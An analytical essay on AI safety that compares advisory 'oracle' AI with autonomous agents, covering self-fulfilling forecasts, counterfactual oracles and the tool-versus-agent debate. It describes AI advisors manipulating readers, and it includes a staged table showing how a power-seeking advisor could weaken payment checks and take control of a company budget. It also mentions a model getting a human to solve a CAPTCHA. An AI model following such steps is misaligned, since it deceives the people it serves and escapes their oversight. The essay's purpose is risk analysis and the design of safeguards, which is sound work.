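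Suppose a widely trusted advisor announces the chance of a run on a bank. If it announces 40%, some customers withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is indeed 40%. If it announces 99%, nearly everyone rushes to the bank, and the chance is indeed 99%. A common way to reward forecasts is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. An accurate forecast of q has an expected log score of

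q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This gives an expected score of about −0.67 for a forecast of 40% and −0.06 for 99%. A predictor that maximises its score through its own effect on the world therefore announces the run. It gains from certainty, not from the customers' losses, so a third accurate forecast, of 1%, would score as well as 99%.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company whose prediction machine is becoming more and more useful. Its staff realise that the machine might minimise its errors by making its predictions come true or by making the world easier to predict, even though nobody gave it any goal except accuracy. Scoring an advisor only on accuracy can therefore still give it a reason to steer events if the score depends on events that its own forecasts influence.

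One possible solution is to ask about every answer the advisor might give. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the Predictor, "If you were to output q, what would the probability be?" for different values of q. Other software then compares the results, so the Predictor doesn't choose among them. However, they call ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions an open problem. Most values of q are never announced, so nobody can check what would have happened if they had been.

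Someone still has to write a rule for choosing between 40% and 99%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the least committal forecast, which here is 40%. But if the accurate forecasts were 1% and 40%, the same rule would select 40%, and publishing that forecast would make the run forty times as likely. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding software to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, provided that people can audit the rule. This seems sensible for a bank run, but the system would then be openly steering its readers, and someone must decide what counts as harm.

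Heitzig would rather remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced it. Using the log score would still leave a choice between 10% and 90%, because they score the same. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a range of probabilities set by a fixed mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the probability of success if the oracle stays silent, and the other is the probability people would reach by asking again after each new answer until it stopped changing.

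In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the oracle stays silent, and that repeated questions would raise its answer to 40% and no further. The oracle then reports "between 30% and 40%". The rule favours whichever self-fulfilling forecast people would reach from silence, but the designers fixed that preference in advance and the oracle can't change it. Heitzig also describes a version that treats all self-fulfilling forecasts equally. Here its range would have to extend from 30% to 99%, which is so wide that it would be little help to anyone deciding whether to move their money.

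### Whether training produces the intended goal

All of these designs specify what earns reward, or what training aims at. As Turner argued about reward in general, this doesn't guarantee that the trained model will have the matching goal. A counterfactual oracle, for example, is trained only on cases where nobody read its answer. In those cases, a model with the goal of forecasting what happens if nobody reads the answer earns exactly as much reward as one with the goal of getting the best score by any means, including by influencing any readers. The two models would behave differently only when people read the answers, and training gets no feedback from those cases.

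The network in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment had 128 hidden neurons and received only the name of a company, so it could hardly have learned the second goal. A large language model has learned a lot about how readers react to forecasts, but it may still learn the first goal, because nothing in the training favours the second.

Bengio and colleagues try to turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a safety filter, would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a set amount. One of their examples of harm is a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in a single actor. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply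 that share. Then

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, suppose the harm requires a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000.

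The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But the assumption matters a great deal, because a single bias, such as underestimating the harm in friendly messages, could produce all 10,000 errors at once, and such biases are common in trained networks. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a failed search wouldn't prove that it is small.

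Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might contain a hidden optimiser with beliefs that never appear in the network's stated reasoning. They reply that such an optimiser would have to make coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises. This argument is more convincing for sustained deception than for a few slanted answers to rare questions, which would hardly affect the training score.

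Even so, these designs remove a known cause of bad goals in current practice, which is training on users' approval. That training directly rewards a model for pleasing people, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to do so within a few cycles. A design without that reward may still produce a bad goal by accident.

### What the director could still ask

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the Predictor's forecasts, but many people want something else. A director with 400 possible suppliers could ask how likely each is to deliver on time and then choose one. This would take 400 questions, but the director would keep control of the goal. The Predictor might withhold some answers, because its safety filter blocks any that seem too likely to cause harm.

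This method doesn't work for writing a letter to the bank. There are too many possible letters to ask about each one, so something has to search for letters likely to get the loan. That search selects words for their effect on a reader, which the designs were meant to prevent.

Fornasiere and colleagues divide the work between a generator, which proposes ideas and arguments, and a neutral estimator, which judges them. They argue that the generator need not be trustworthy, because the estimator can recognise a misleading argument. The estimator should catch false claims and dangerous proposals, but it gives less protection against selective proposals. A generator with an agenda could influence the director by choosing which letters to propose. The estimator might correctly give a letter a 70% chance of getting the loan, but the director would never see a better letter that the generator had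 left out.

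## Whether a capable advisor is any safer than an autonomous agent

Suppose the designs that try to keep an advisor free of outcome-directed goals don't work, or that no company adopts them. The main obstacle between the advisor's goal and the world is then the person who reads its messages. Some people argue that this person makes no real difference once the advisor is capable enough. Their argument has four premises:

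1. The advisor is capable enough to predict how people will react to what it writes.
2. It has an outcome-directed goal that conflicts with what those people want.
3. They act on its output.
4. They can't tell when it is steering them and when it is helping.

If all four hold, the advisor is still dangerous, because it can bring about outcomes that its readers would reject if they understood them. But it may be less dangerous than an autonomous agent with the same goal and abilities. It would be as dangerous only if working through people put it at no disadvantage, or if what it gained from them made up for the disadvantage.

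### What the premises require

Capability here has to include skill with people. A model that designs excellent turbines but misreads the director can't choose its words for their effect. This skill needn't be superhuman, since an existing coding agent swayed experts on questions with no clear right answer. But an agent that wants to move money may only need to understand the payment software, while an advisor with the same aim has to understand everyone whose approval the payment needs. An advisor therefore needs much more persuasive skill to match the agent than to be dangerous.

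The advisor's goal has to conflict with what the readers want, because otherwise the advisor would steer them where they were already going. A small conflict is enough, since even a mild preference for being consulted again could tip many close decisions.

Which advice people follow matters more than how often they follow advice. A low compliance rate limits the possible loss, but less so when a decision can't be undone. A director might follow 95% of the model's suggestions about wording and scheduling but ignore all its advice on payments. An advisor whose goal is to acquire money would gain little from this director. To gain as much as an autonomous agent could, it would need people to follow its advice nearly always on the decisions that matter to its goal.

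The plan also works only if readers miss the steering for as long as it lasts. If they recognise steering in one out of ten messages that contain it, and the plan takes 20 such messages, the chance that they miss it every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%. This assumes that the chance of recognising steering is independent for each message, and that people who notice bad advice see it as steering. But most people who catch a chatbot giving bad advice assume, usually correctly, that it made a mistake.

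### The case against tool AI

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that shows plans to its user sounds safe only when described in English. A programmer would have to turn that description into instructions. For example, the program could predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Such a program selects text for its effect on the user's mind, even though its designers wanted only a clear display.

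Explaining a plan is also harder than displaying a route. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. Similarly, an AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as described. A biologist today could check the folding with other software, but would then have to trust that software instead.

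Demanding plans that people can understand creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports with 99.999% confidence that death is near and unavoidable, and predicts that the patient will commit suicide after reading this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. An AI scored on the accuracy of what it tells people could favour this answer. If it were scored only on results, it could favour a useful lie instead.

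These are arguments that an advisor is still dangerous, but Yudkowsky didn't claim that it is as dangerous as an autonomous agent. He wanted specialists to work out how the risk from an AI that needs human approval compares with the risk from one that acts without it. He admitted that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion". He mainly objected to Karnofsky's view that a tool would make such specialists unnecessary.

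Bostrom was unsure how to rank these systems for safety, partly because so much could depend on a single human controller. He also wrote in *Superintelligence* that an explicitly agent-like structure could increase "predictability and transparency". If designers write down an agent's goal, they at least know what it is meant to pursue, whereas a supposedly goal-less tool may contain a search process that nobody has examined. This argument is much weaker now that developers train large neural networks instead of writing out their goals, because a goal is about as hard to read from an agent's weights as from an advisor's.

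Other critics argue that advisors won't remain advisors. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that customers want to be at their destination rather than have good directions to it. An agent can also always choose to only talk, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

One of Gwern's examples is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A company with a director whose contribution had shrunk in this way would do worse than a competitor without one.

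Chess may exaggerate how quickly this happens, because everyone agrees on who won. A company's aims are often in dispute, and the director may be the only person who can say what they are. Gwern also counts an AI's internal choices, such as which part of a document to examine closely, as a kind of agency that makes it more intelligent. That is probably right, but those choices give it no control over the director. The essay argues convincingly that there is pressure to automate decisions. This pressure makes advisory AI an unreliable long-term policy, but it doesn't make an AI that remains an advisor as dangerous as an agent.

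An advisor could also recommend that people make it an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong observes that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the available resources. For almost any goal, a good plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just involve people consulting the tool often and always following its advice.

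More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that the labs want this because their customers want agents. It also describes an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep programs out of websites. In that case, a person carried out a step that the model couldn't do itself.

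### The case for advisors

Karnofsky anticipated the argument that people would build agents to get ahead. In the part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he answered that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent for quick gain would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures that prevent such launches. This is a good reply to the institute he was criticising, but it gives no reason to expect that people will build only tools.

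Karnofsky's plan for tool AI included a gradual reduction in human review. If a tool needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why, and people would decide. Once certain review steps had clearly worked as intended, programmers could let the tool skip them. This is a sensible way to run software, but an advisor seeking influence could earn the same freedom by behaving well during the review.

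Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, used the competition argument in favor of oracles. However safe an AI design is, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so at some point people have to agree to stop. Byrnes thought the oracle stage was the best point, because inspectors could check the simple rule that a general AI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". A rule about how much initiative an agent may take would be far vaguer. Stopping at oracles would also leave a higher technical barrier to building unsafe AI than stopping at well-behaved agents, which a rogue employee could easily modify.

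Byrnes assumed that researchers had already made oracles honest, so his argument leaves out the conflict of goals. In 2022 he added that the post contained errors and didn't reflect his current thinking. A rule that an advisor may only output pixels treats an advisor that people ignore and one that they always obey as equally acceptable. The rule would still help an inspector confirm that nothing happens without a human step, which is much easier to verify than whether the human is paying attention.

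The most detailed defence comes from Eric Drexler, whose idea of confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticised in 1993. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that many specialised AI services could provide everything people want from a general agent. He accepted that an advisor optimised for results has a reason to manipulate its clients' decisions, but argued that this reason disappears if the advisor is optimised for the results an action would have if the client took it.

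Suppose plan A would earn the company £10 million and plan B £6 million, but the director would accept A with a probability of 30% and B with a probability of 80%. If doing neither earns nothing, then

- optimised for results: A is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, B is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8
- optimised for results if accepted: A is worth 10, B is worth 6

An advisor optimised for results recommends B, or looks for wording that would get A accepted more than 48% of the time. Drexler's advisor recommends A and gains nothing from persuasive wording.

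This would be an improvement, but Armstrong's argument reveals a gap. The plan with the best results if accepted might be to give the advisor more data and consult it every day. The advisor would then recommend more influence for itself without trying to persuade anyone to accept it. Drexler also warned that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to clients for bad reasons.

### Where people get in the way

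The most obvious practical difference between an advisor and an agent with the same goal and abilities is speed. If the director's part takes one hour of a ten-hour decision, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than ten times faster. The delay also gives people time to notice mistakes. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The losses would have built up far more slowly if an employee had needed to approve each trade.

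Trading firms don't leave each trade to a human because the delay would lose them money. Delay matters much less when a company sets its annual budget. Drexler expects competitive pressure to give little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that seems right for decisions that take months anyway. But a slow decision also gives an advisor more time to influence people.

The director can also refuse the advice, which requires no technical skill. Stopping an agent requires someone to notice what it is doing and have the means to interrupt it, whereas an advisor's plan stops if nobody acts on it. I think this is the largest advantage of an advisor, but it shrinks as approval becomes a habit and disappears if the company treats silence as consent.

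An advisor may also get more attempts than an agent, because a refusal can have little consequence for it. A company will probably shut down an agent that tries to transfer money without permission and fails. If an advisor recommends a bad transfer and the director says no, it has made one poor suggestion and can make another next month.

An advisor leaves a written record of everything it did, though not of its reasons. In 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. An agent leaves logs too, but with enough access it could alter them, which an advisor can't do unaided.

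A person reading an AI's advice can also ask someone else. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could make people overconfident in it, and said that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman said that no sensitive information went into the systems.

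Nothing in these reports shows that a chatbot changed Swedish policy. The use Kristersson described is fairly safe because he consults rival companies' systems and already has human advisors. It would be more dangerous if he consulted the chatbots first and his human advisors only commented on the chatbots' suggestions.

Rival systems can also share a bias. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models might express about AI development. A prime minister who asked two models how strictly to regulate AI might then get the same slanted answer from both. Two models can make the same mistake without colluding, so this risk could remain even if Drexler is right that deliberate collusion between oracles is fragile and easy to disrupt, presumably by steps such as using systems with different training.

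Most large plans need many people to cooperate. A company director may want to empty the pension fund on a model's advice, but a trustee, a lawyer and someone at the bank would each have to agree. An autonomous agent that can do all their work doesn't need their cooperation. This protection is weaker if they all consult the same model, because it could give each of them a good reason to agree without any of them knowing what it told the others.

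### What an advisor gains from its readers

People also give an advisor access to authority and resources that an agent would have to acquire for itself. A bank's fraud department may block a payment that an agent makes from a company's account without permission, but the bank will carry out the same payment if the company's director orders it on an advisor's recommendation. Banks, courts and employees recognise the authority of certain people, so an advisor to those people can use their credentials and money without stealing them. A prime minister could give an advisor far more than a company director could.

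The director also has reasons to defend the decision. Admitting that it came from a chatbot might be embarrassing, and the director is legally responsible for it anyway. Like the analysts who used a coding agent, the director may repeat the model's arguments without mentioning the model, so an outsider looking for a misbehaving AI would find a director with a plausible explanation.

People may also give an advisor the means to act directly. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people use the government's online services. It's unclear how much it decides, and there is no reason to think that it sought the job. But if a government is willing to present a virtual assistant as a minister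 in order to fight corruption, an advisor with a goal of its own might gain power without asking for it.

These gains matter most when the advisor's goal is to get something its readers already control. Influence over a company's director helps a lot if the advisor's goal is to get the company's money. It helps less if the goal is to copy itself to thousands of computers and the director doesn't know how to do that, although the director could hire someone who does.

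### One plan, two systems

Suppose two AI systems both want control of the company's purchasing budget. One is an agent with access to the payment software, which lets it make small payments. The other can only write to people. They might proceed as follows:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the advisor recommends | Who could stop the advisor | What would defeat that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
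| Learn how money moves | Reads the payment records | Sharing the records with it to improve forecasts | The finance chief | The forecasts do improve |
| Loosen the limits | Splits large payments into small ones | Replacing twelve fixed budgets with one flexible one | The board | The director presents it as their own idea |
| Weaken the checks | Switches off alerts | Reviewing a sample of payments instead of all of them | The auditor | The finance team is overworked |
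| Direct the spending | Sends the money | Particular suppliers | The director | There are hundreds of orders, and most of the advice is good |
| Keep control | Copies the passwords | Paying approved suppliers automatically | The board again | It saves time, and nothing has gone wrong yet |

After the last stage, the advisor's choice of supplier leads to a payment without further approval, so it has become an agent in purchasing decisions. The checks on the autonomous agent are mostly technical, such as payment limits and alerts. The advisor has to get five approvals, and each of its proposals is something an honest consultant might suggest.

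Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has an 80% chance of getting past each technical check, and the company shuts it down the first time it fails. Its chance of completing all five stages is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. If the advisor had a 50% chance of getting each proposal approved and one attempt at each, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

But the advisor can try again after a refusal. Let d be the chance that a refused proposal makes people suspicious enough to stop using the advisor. Its chance of eventually getting through a stage is then

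1/(1 + d)

If refusals never arouse suspicion, d is zero and the advisor always succeeds eventually. It needs ten proposals on average, which takes two and a half years at one proposal a quarter. Its chance of completing all five stages is about 62% at d = 10% and about 13% at d = 50%. The advisor and the autonomous agent are equally likely to succeed at d = 25%.

On these numbers, an advisor can be more dangerous than an agent if people forget which proposals they have refused, and much less dangerous if they keep track. The company could list every proposal that would increase the model's access or reduce someone's oversight of it, including the rejected ones, and have a person who doesn't use the model read the list twice a year. Nobody would need to detect steering in a single message. The list would also include many innocent proposals, since most consultants recommend better data and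 fewer required signatures.

The calculation leaves out a good deal. Over two and a half years, the director might leave or the company might switch models, whereas the agent could do its damage in an afternoon. The advisor's chances would also be worse if the board had never heard of it and better if every board member used it. Still, I think the claim that an advisor is no safer than an agent holds only when the people it advises already control what it seeks, nearly always agree with it, and don't need anyone else's agreement. Otherwise, the four premises support only the conclusion that an advisor is still dangerous.

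### Losing control to advisors that don't seek it

People could also lose control even if no AI advisor sought power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to object. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and those laws make it easier to replace workers.

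In this account, harm can occur without any AI deceiving anyone or having an outcome-directed goal. A director who follows a better forecast and a ministry that lets a model draft its replies are both making reasonable choices. The harm comes from many such choices together, so a reviewer who examined any one of them would find nothing to correct. A whole society stops checking the advice it gets, as the driver stopped checking the directions, and its institutions change in the meantime.

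Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about AI replacing people. Restricting AI to advice helps more against this danger than the debate about power-seeking would suggest, because a company whose staff carry out an AI's advice still pays wages, and the staff still pay taxes and can still go on strike. The board can still question a director who agrees with everything the model writes, and the courts can still hold that director responsible.

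This benefit lasts only as long as the company has a reason to keep people in those jobs. If they only pass on the model's instructions, a competitor can automate the same jobs, and Gwern's argument about economic pressure applies fully. A law could require a human signature, but that wouldn't improve the signer's judgement. People who had stopped exercising judgement might also be bad at noticing when they should start again.

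A good advisor might help prevent this outcome by warning the director that the company was losing the ability to work without it, or warning a government that its citizens were losing their bargaining power. *Good AI Epistemics* compares such an advisor to a doctor, who serves a patient's health and not just the patient's preferences, and who also has obligations to the public. The post names sycophancy as one obstacle. A director who enjoys the convenience won't want to hear that it is a problem, and an advisor trained to please would have little reason to mention it.
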